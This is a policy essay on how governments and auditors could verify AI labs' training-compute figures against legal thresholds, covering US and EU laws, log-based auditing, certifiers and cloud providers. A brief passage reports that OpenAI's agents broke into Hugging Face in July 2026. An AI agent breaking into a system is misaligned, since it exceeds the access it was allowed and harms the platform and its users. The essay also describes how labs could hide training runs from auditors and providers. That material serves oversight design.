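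Another suggestion is to look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This test can't distinguish an honest lab with excellent methods from a lab with ordinary methods that underreports its compute. If Anthropic's recent figures are accurate, its models are the sort this test would flag. The test is still a reasonable way to decide which labs to question, provided the regulator can then determine which explanation is correct.

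Whistleblowers can help with both problems. An engineer knows whether a training run took place and roughly how large it was, without needing a formula. The AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for such reports, which could probably reveal more for the effort involved than their other proposals. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

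### The American order that asked for compute reports

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

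The order also set a threshold for clusters, at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Anyone who acquired or owned such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the order's threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations, in about 29 days. A government that knew of every such cluster would at least have known where to look for large unreported runs.

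Whether a cluster crossed the reporting threshold could depend on the number format used to calculate its peak speed. Erben and colleagues note that xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Those chips have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit format, just under the threshold, but almost twice the threshold in 8-bit format.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, a branch of the Department of Commerce, proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company that planned to exceed either threshold within six months would have had to notify the bureau and then answer detailed questions. The company would have calculated the figures itself, and no outside auditor would have reviewed them.

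The government could enforce these requests, though, because the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate crime that carries up to five years. The fine is trivial for a large lab, but the prospect of prison might deter executives. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule.

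### The June 2026 order and the state laws

Trump's own order of June 2026 instead calls for a voluntary framework in which labs give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether participating labs hand over compute figures or whether officials examine the evidence for them. A lab can decline to take part without breaking any rule, but if it takes part and knowingly gives a false number, the ban on lying to federal agencies would still apply.

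Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the order should go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can respond.

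California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed of the state laws. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar definitions and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

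Both laws rely on the developer to work out whether a model is above 10^26 operations. The state learns the answer indirectly, from whether the developer publishes the documents required for frontier models. A lab that wrongly decided its model was below the threshold would send the state nothing to check. However, SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic risks and violations, so if a lab hid a model, someone who had worked on it might come forward.

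### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). AI bills have generally moved slowly in the House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the floor.

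The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill aims to pre-empt. States could no longer set their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for developers on catastrophic risks. The federal rules would therefore have to serve the purposes of the state rules, and they provide more mechanisms for doing so.

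The bill defines three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large ones would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess whether their safety measures are good enough.

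The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give outside verification organizations access to unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as they reasonably need it for their work. A developer could require them to read documents on its premises or forbid them to take copies. If it significantly restricted what an organization could see, the organization would have to describe the restriction in its report.

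But nobody has the job of checking compute. The bill requires large developers to register with the Department of Commerce, and the form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The report that accompanies each new model covers the model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Neither includes the number of operations. An auditor could probably examine training records to establish which models the framework should cover, but the bill doesn't require it.

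| Rule | Who calculates the figure | Who receives it | Who may inspect the evidence | What a false figure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | Nobody | No required auditor; the attorney general may investigate | No specific penalty; up to $1 million per violation if a large developer misses a duty as a result |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | The developer | Nobody automatically | No required auditor; state officials may investigate | No specific penalty; up to $1 million for a first missed duty and $3 million for later ones |
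| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer | Nobody automatically | Annual auditors and licensed verification organizations, as far as their work requires | No specific penalty; up to $1 million per day for a missed duty |

The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers only the subjects that a model's report has to address, and compute isn't one of them. A developer that volunteered a false compute figure in the report might not violate the ban. It would be liable if it used the false figure to avoid writing the report, but a prosecutor would first have to discover that the model was above 10^26. By contrast, false information on the registration form, such as a wrong address, would cost a developer $10,000 a day.

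### Frontier models below the American line

If Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models is correct and some models below 10^26 FLOP did advance the frontier, a model can be among the best in the world without meeting the definition of a frontier model in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act.

The laws might still cover Anthropic as a company, because training one model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's largest models may well have crossed that line. Duties that apply to each frontier model would still skip its smaller models. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers don't close this gap, because they apply only to companies that are already frontier developers. A lab that spent $10 billion on research and kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would be in none of the three tiers. The bill's sponsors present spending as a way to spare small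 companies. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to large research investments avoids one-size-fits-all mandates. A spending test could also cover labs that spend heavily but stay below the compute threshold, if it were an alternative to the compute test instead of an addition to it. Spending would also be easier to check than compute, since accountants already audit it, though they would need rules about which costs count as AI development.

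The European threshold works better because a model only has to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate one that falls short. Anthropic's upper limit doesn't prove that all these models exceed the European threshold, but Nesov's revised guess would put the Opus 4 series between the two thresholds.

### Higher or lower?

Anthropic wants American law to use 10^25 FLOP as well, and in October 2026 it circulated a draft bill in Congress that would treat models above that level as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the end of November, he added that the cutoff was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models and that compliance costs could give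 well-funded labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks has a point about small companies. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million, and a trend of a dollar buying about 1.35 times as much compute each year. On those figures, the same run would cost less than $4 million in 2026, which many start-ups can afford. The comparison with 10^27 FLOP looks weaker, because Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models is a tenth of that.

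The compute threshold alone is also a poor way to compare the two bills, because Anthropic's would cover more models but the FRONTIER Act would demand more of the developers it covers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

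In 2025, Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the European threshold instead, from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and would overstretch a regulator with limited staff. They wanted to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A compute threshold would do that as long as those models also had the largest training runs. Anthropic's statement casts doubt on that assumption, and 10^26 now looks too high.

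Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, which undermines fixed thresholds. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the 2023 order would need only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to consider such advances when they review its threshold, but would only let them raise it. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, which only Congress could do. The EU can adjust its own threshold in either direction.

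Some critics would abandon compute thresholds altogether. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability had become too unpredictable, since small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold needn't catch every dangerous model if the regulator can designate the ones it misses. Compute can also be estimated before training begins, unlike a test score. Regulators can therefore use the threshold to decide which labs must answer questions first, then use tests of the finished model to decide what happens next. That seems the best argument for keeping the threshold, but it fits the European law much better than the American ones, under which models below the threshold mostly escape scrutiny.

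Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover Anthropic's efficient models, but the lower threshold would be harder to enforce. At 40% utilisation, a lab needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in a month, but only about 10,000 to reach 10^25. There are many more clusters of the smaller size, and a lab could more easily rent one for an undeclared run without attracting attention.

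## Could a government institute or a private auditor certify the figure from a lab's records?

An auditor with good access to a lab's records could probably certify the size of a declared training run. Certifying that the lab had left nothing out would be much harder. No institute or auditor appears to have published either kind of certificate, so the evidence comes from a detailed proposal for auditing compute and from outside reviews that labs have allowed on other subjects.

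### A log of every job

Dean and Larsen designed their scheme to slow AI development. Companies would shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable, and outsiders would need a way to confirm the shift. Each company would start by logging every job on its chips.

Each log entry would give the type of chip, the time window, the chip-hours and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also identify the code and data, and link to any jobs or AI agents the job started. When a model answers customers, the log would record how many tokens the model processed and whether its answers later went into training.

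Next, the company would convert all chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because a large lab uses several kinds of chip. AI models and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to capabilities. Research that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition and there are many edge cases. The company would also estimate idle time, which includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that aren't yet in use. In their example summary, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19% and idle chips 7%.

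Along with the summary, the company would publish its conversion rates, its methods, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as something other than capabilities research. It would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

A sample of 30 would probably expose mislabelling on a large scale but could easily miss a small amount. If the company has mislabelled a fraction f of the compute in that category, the chance that n random draws include at least one mislabelled project is:

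1 − (1 − f)^n

With 30 draws, the chance of catching mislabelling is 96% if the company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute, but only 26% if it has mislabelled a hundredth. Catching a hundredth with 95% confidence would take about 300 draws. These figures assume that whoever reads the descriptions can recognise a mislabelled project.

The last step is for an outside auditor to verify the summary. Lifland, who argues for the same kind of disclosure, says the auditor has to confirm both that the chips they can see did what the company reports and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see. Sampling from the log helps only with the first, because hidden jobs aren't in the log.

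### How much a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A limit on research would give companies a strong reason to evade it. A company could hide some chips from the auditor, run work on someone else's machines, or describe capabilities research as something else. The last two don't require a deliberate lie, since staff under pressure could settle every doubtful case in the company's favour.

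Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that sort of pressure. This figure is a projection, not a measurement from a working system. They published the proposal quickly because they thought it urgent, and they write that they aren't very confident in any given detail of it. To keep the error that low, the auditor would have to know about nearly all the chips a company can use and be able to tell what most of the jobs were for.

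Whether 6% is good enough depends on what the auditor is trying to certify. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a lab that reported using 15% for capabilities research, the cap that Dean and Larsen discuss, might really be using 21%. That would still be far below the 64% in their example, so the audit would be accurate enough to confirm a big reduction.

For somebody trying to rule out an undeclared training run, the same error is enormous. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $600 million. At $4 per chip-hour, it would pay for 150 million hours on H100s, and at 40% utilisation:

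1.5 × 10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This calculation is rough because some of the money went on things other than chips, but it suggests that a leading lab's unexplained compute could be enough for a training run of twice the American threshold. At a lab a tenth of the size, a 6% error would leave about 2 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, so an auditor could rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25.

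### From the log to one model's figure

Dean and Larsen's log records hours, not operations, so an auditor would have to calculate the training figure for a particular model. The auditor could start from the finished model and follow the log's links back to every job that contributed to it. For each job, they would multiply the chip-hours by the peak speed of the chip actually used and by the utilisation. The common unit wouldn't help much, because it adjusts for the chips' quality as well as their speed.

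The run in the worked example used 10,000 chips for 2.25 million seconds, or 6.25 million chip-hours. Suppose the log also links the model to some private training text and a stage of reinforcement learning, with these invented figures:

| Job | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.25 million | 40% | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating training text | 1.5 million | 20% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
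| Attempting tasks in reinforcement learning | 2 million | 10% | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| Updating the model in reinforcement learning | 0.5 million | 30% | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 10.25 million | | 1.13 × 10^25 |

Pretraining alone is below the European threshold, but the total is above it. If the log didn't link the text and the attempts to this model, the auditor would get 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and certify the model as below the threshold. An auditor who knew only the pretraining utilisation of 40% and applied it to all the hours would get 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30% too much. The log would therefore also need a measured utilisation for each job, which Dean and Larsen's list of entries doesn't include.

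Certifying the figure is in one way easier than auditing a slowdown. The auditor only has to establish which jobs fed into the model, under a definition everybody has agreed in advance, and doesn't have to decide whether a project is really safety research.

### Checking the log against other records

An auditor with only the log would have to trust whoever wrote it, so they would want to compare it with records kept for other reasons. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips, keeps its own history because engineers need it to run the cluster. A dishonest lab would have to alter that history too, without the engineers noticing.

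Checkpoints are copies of the model that a lab saves during training in case of a crash. An auditor can count the parameters in a checkpoint directly. The dates and step numbers on a series of checkpoints show how fast training went, and multiplying the number of steps by the tokens in each step gives the total number of tokens. The auditor can then use the parameter and token counts to make a second estimate of training compute and compare it with the estimate based on hours. This comparison is more useful than the ones labs publish because the hours come from the scheduler and the parameter count comes from the saved model, though the lab still holds both records.

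Purchase records and rental invoices set an upper limit on the total. A lab with 10,000 chips can't have used more than 240,000 chip-hours in a day. Power bills provide a similar limit. If each H100, together with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the pretraining run in the example would have used roughly 9 gigawatt-hours. A bill covers everything running at a site, so it can reveal a large discrepancy but can't confirm one model's figure.

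These last records have the advantage that companies outside the lab hold matching ones. The chip supplier knows how many chips it sold, the power company knows what it charged, and a cloud provider has billing records for the machines it rented out.

### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors have long dealt with both parts of Lifland's problem. They look for invented sales by picking entries from a company's ledger and asking for the delivery notes, and for missing sales by picking delivery notes and checking that each one appears in the ledger. A compute auditor would likewise pick jobs from the log and ask for the checkpoints, then pick chips in the data centre and check that the log accounts for their hours.

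The second test works only if the auditor starts from a complete list of chips, and the lab shouldn't be the only one to supply it. An auditor who accepted the lab's own list of data centres would be making a mistake similar to EY's in its audits of Wirecard, a German payments company. For years, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the company's cash balances directly with the bank. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash on its books probably didn't exist.

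Financial auditors decide how large an error would matter to someone relying on the accounts, then do enough work to find errors of that size. An auditor certifying that a model is below 10^25 FLOP could do the same. If the lab reports 2 × 10^24, the figure would have to be too low by a factor of five to change the answer, and a few rough checks might be enough. If it reports 9 × 10^24, there is little room for error, so the auditor would have to go through every sizable job.

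The other lesson is to make executives personally liable. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Dean and Larsen want something similar for compute. They would start by putting the summaries in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial disclosures or make them a direct legal duty. They expect that executives would order plenty of internal checks to avoid signing something false. That prediction seems right to me, although personal liability gives no protection against staff who deceive the leadership.

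### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has already published some of the figures that such a summary would contain. In September 2026 it estimated that, in the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute and research led by AI used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

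These are shares of research compute, so nobody can calculate from them how many operations went into a model. They also cover a single week. A lab's chip use can change a lot when a large training run starts or ends, so a company that chose its own week could choose a flattering one. Regular summaries, like the fortnightly ones Dean and Larsen suggest, would largely remove that choice.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of it went on research and development, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went on serving customers. An auditor could check whether a log for those six months showed roughly the same split as the filing. The published July figures can't be used for this check, because they fall just after that period and divide up only the research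 part.

### Four levels of assurance

How far anyone should trust an audit depends on what the auditor had to take from the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system.
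- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 has auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and look more widely at the company's systems and processes.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons.

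At AAL-1, a certifier could check the arithmetic and judge whether the inputs were plausible, but would have to trust the lab for the inputs themselves. An AAL-2 audit could include the comparisons with schedulers, checkpoints and invoices. That might satisfy a regulator who wants to know whether a declared model is above or below a threshold. A rival lab or foreign government that suspects a secret training run would want AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

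A certificate would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. For compute, the obvious condition is that the lab does not train the model further. A model certified at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the European threshold after a few months of updates.

### The possible certifiers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models, mainly under voluntary agreements with the labs. The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand documents. Private auditors, such as the non-profit METR, have whatever access a lab grants them.

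Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations to monitor measures such as its compute allocation. They would get desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

| Certifier | Access to records | Main skill | Who pays | Threat to independence | Who sees the result |
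|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | What the lab agrees to | Testing models | British government | Ministers, and the need to keep labs cooperating | The government; the public sees what the institute publishes |
| CAISI | What the lab agrees to | Testing models and developing standards | US government | The administration of the day, and the need to keep labs cooperating | The government; the public sees what CAISI publishes |
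| EU AI Office | Can demand documents | Supervising compliance | EU | Political and trade pressure | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Private auditor | What the contract allows | Varies by firm | Often the lab; donors in METR's case | Wanting to be invited back | The lab, then the public after any redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to that of internal risk staff | Assessing risks from inside | The lab or outside funders | Daily contact with the people they check | The public, if the lab keeps its promise |

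The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, but it would need more people who understand how training clusters work. The British and American institutes have technical staff, but testing a finished model takes different skills from tracing its training through millions of log entries. CAISI, the American institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency responsible for measurement standards, so it is well placed to write rules for counting operations.

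Accounting firms know how to sample records and confirm them with third parties, but few accountants could tell whether a reinforcement learning job had fed into a particular model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A team of accountants and cluster engineers with the AI Office's legal powers could probably certify the figure better than any of the five alone.

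Someone who spends months in a lab hears about the big training runs, so an embedded evaluator could notice if one of them never appeared in the log. That omission is hard to detect from documents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the choice as one between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence and less access.

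Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the right kind of access depends on the question. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many questions it could ask. More questions and larger auditors helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped its real answer for another one. A compute auditor needs logs most and might not have to run the model at all, but the researchers didn't test access to logs, which they mention only as a possible extension.

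### The closest precedent

None of these bodies appears to have audited a training compute figure. The nearest case came in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Part of that argument was that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the increase in effective compute between the two models mattered.

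Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase, and METR asked for more detail about the calculation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the private evidence as existing internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. Reviewing such evidence is a weaker check than recalculating a figure from training logs.

Anthropic withheld the number from the public. METR agreed with the redaction but asked the company to summarize what it had withheld, and the final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate. METR also stated that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions material to its assessment. Readers therefore learned that an outsider had seen the estimate and found it consistent with low risk, but not the estimate itself, its baseline or its margin of error. A certificate would need to cover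 all three in some form.

### Auditors that the lab chooses

A lab that picks its auditor and sets the terms can limit what the auditor finds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues point out that it consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens used in the inquiry.

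METR had far more time for its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. The difference between six days and 11 weeks shows how heavily an assessment depends on the lab's goodwill when no law sets the terms.

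METR's defence is that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for these reviews, although it does accept access and tokens. It has also published unfavourable findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. An auditor anxious to please would probably have been gentler. Still, METR's record doesn't guarantee that an auditor paid by its client would publish such findings.

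Financial auditing suggests that the payment problem is manageable but needs outside supervision. Companies pay their own auditors, and before the 2001 Enron scandal, Enron was also paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. In response, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. California has taken a step in this direction with SB 813, which Stan describes as a plan to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

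### Political pressure

Government institutes don't need a lab's money, but they answer to politicians. Both the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025 as their governments' priorities changed. A government that wanted its own companies to win might prefer not to learn that one of them had crossed a threshold, and a government that disliked a company might use an audit to punish it.

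Compute figures are less vulnerable to government abuse or incompetence than most things an institute might assess. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on risk assessments are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because those assessments are subjective. An official who wanted to misstate a count of operations would have to change a definition or contradict a record, and another auditor with the same records could catch it. This is a good reason to have any figure on which a lot depends checked by two certifiers, either from different countries or one public and one private.

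### Disputes over publication

Labs and auditors may also disagree about what the public can read. Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would be free to publish their findings, but Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment that autumn. In an explanation METR quotes, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

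The company's concern is reasonable and could apply to an exact compute figure, from which rivals could learn something about how efficiently a lab trains. But a certificate could give only an upper limit. "Below 10^26 FLOP, counting pretraining and all later stages" would reveal little more than McCandlish has already posted about most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. For a compute certificate, the lab and auditor could agree on the wording for each possible result, including a failure, before the audit begins, so that the lab couldn't negotiate over it after seeing the result.

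## Could cloud providers vouch for what was trained on their machines?

An auditor looking for hidden training runs needs a list of chips from somebody other than the lab. When a lab rents chips from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, the provider already has such a list and meters the machines for billing. The provider could therefore confirm how much computing the lab had available, though usually not what the lab did with it.

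### What a provider sees

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) lists what providers can observe without opening a customer's code or data. The list is based partly on privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers.

| Record | What it shows | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often, with enough effort |
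| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Yes, but at a cost in efficiency |
| Network traffic between machines | Which machines worked on the same job | Yes, but at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity inside each chip | The closest measure of operations performed | Yes, but at a cost in efficiency |
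| Code and data | Which model the customer trained, and how | Providers normally can't inspect these |

Readings from inside the chips are the most useful and the hardest to get. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines and run all the software themselves, so the provider controls little more than the network and the building. The common reading called GPU utilisation can also mislead, because it usually gives the share of time a chip was busy, and a chip can be busy all day while running at a third of its peak speed.

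### From a bill to an upper limit

Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer with 60,000 H100s for 90 days. From the billing records alone, the provider can calculate the most these chips could have done in 16-bit arithmetic:

6 × 10^4 chips × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

If the customer might have used 8-bit arithmetic, the limit doubles to 9.2 × 10^26.

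At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, the chips would have performed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. (They present 60,000 chips as the number needed for 10^26, but by this formula about 38,000 would be enough.) If the provider knew only that utilisation was in the usual range of 20% to 60%, its estimate would range from 9.2 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and it couldn't tell whether the customer had crossed the American threshold.

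Even that range assumes every hour went into one training run. If the customer spent 40% of the hours serving users and running experiments, the run would come to only 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 34% utilisation, and the bill would be the same.

The upper limit is much better for ruling out large training runs by small customers. In 90 days, 6,000 H100s can't exceed 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP even if they run constantly at their 8-bit peak. The provider could vouch that nobody trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP on those chips in that time, without knowing anything about the customer's work.

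Measurements from inside the chips would tighten the limit for large customers, though they would include any recomputation, which the European figure leaves out.

### Telling training from other work

Providers might also be able to recognise a training run from its pattern of activity. In pretraining, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained classifiers on readings like these. Heim and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on which classifiers distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

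They doubt that this result would carry over to a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 of the other jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who deliberately disguise their work.

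Training has also changed since 2024. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be producing attempts at tasks, as roughly four in five were for Beam, and this is the same kind of computation as answering users. Network traffic might distinguish the two, since answers to users leave the data centre and most attempts at tasks don't. That difference would be less clear if a lab let its models browse the web during training.

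### Using providers like banks

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers roughly as they use banks. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transfers, and they can freeze accounts. Cloud providers would protect models from theft, record how customers use their computers, verify customers' claims about that use, and cut off customers who break the rules.

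The provider would first ask the customer what a large rental was for. A lab might declare that it planned several small training runs rather than one large one. The provider would compare this with the chips, the hours and its technical readings, ask questions if they didn't match, and go to the regulator only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could also refuse access to the chips until the lab proved that it had notified the government of a planned run.

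A lab could try to evade this by splitting its work between providers. It could rent 60,000 H100s from one provider for 45 days, save a checkpoint, and finish on another provider's machines. At 34% utilisation, each provider would see 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, although the whole run took 1.6 × 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total, and to find a way to share information while protecting customers' privacy.

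They also thought such splitting would be impractical. The threshold was slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models, and they expected the next generation to need about ten times as much, so a lab would have to spread its run over more than ten providers. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic says it has advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. A lab that needs only slightly more compute than the threshold can split its run between two providers.

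### The American attempt to require reports

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making cloud providers report some of the AI training done on their machines. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of that customer. Providers would also have had 15 days to report any deal they knew could lead to a foreign customer training a large model with the potential to aid cyberattacks. They would have had to give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip, and certify that each report was true, correct and complete.

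This report would have resembled a compute certificate, but the provider would normally have filed it before or soon after training began, so the number of operations would have been a forecast, probably the customer's own. The rule also exempted American customers with only American owners, which would have left out much of frontier AI development. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule mainly as a defence against foreign hackers.

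A provider could have owed a penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the 60,000 H100s in the example for 90 days would cost about $260 million, so the penalty for hiding the deal could have been about $520 million.

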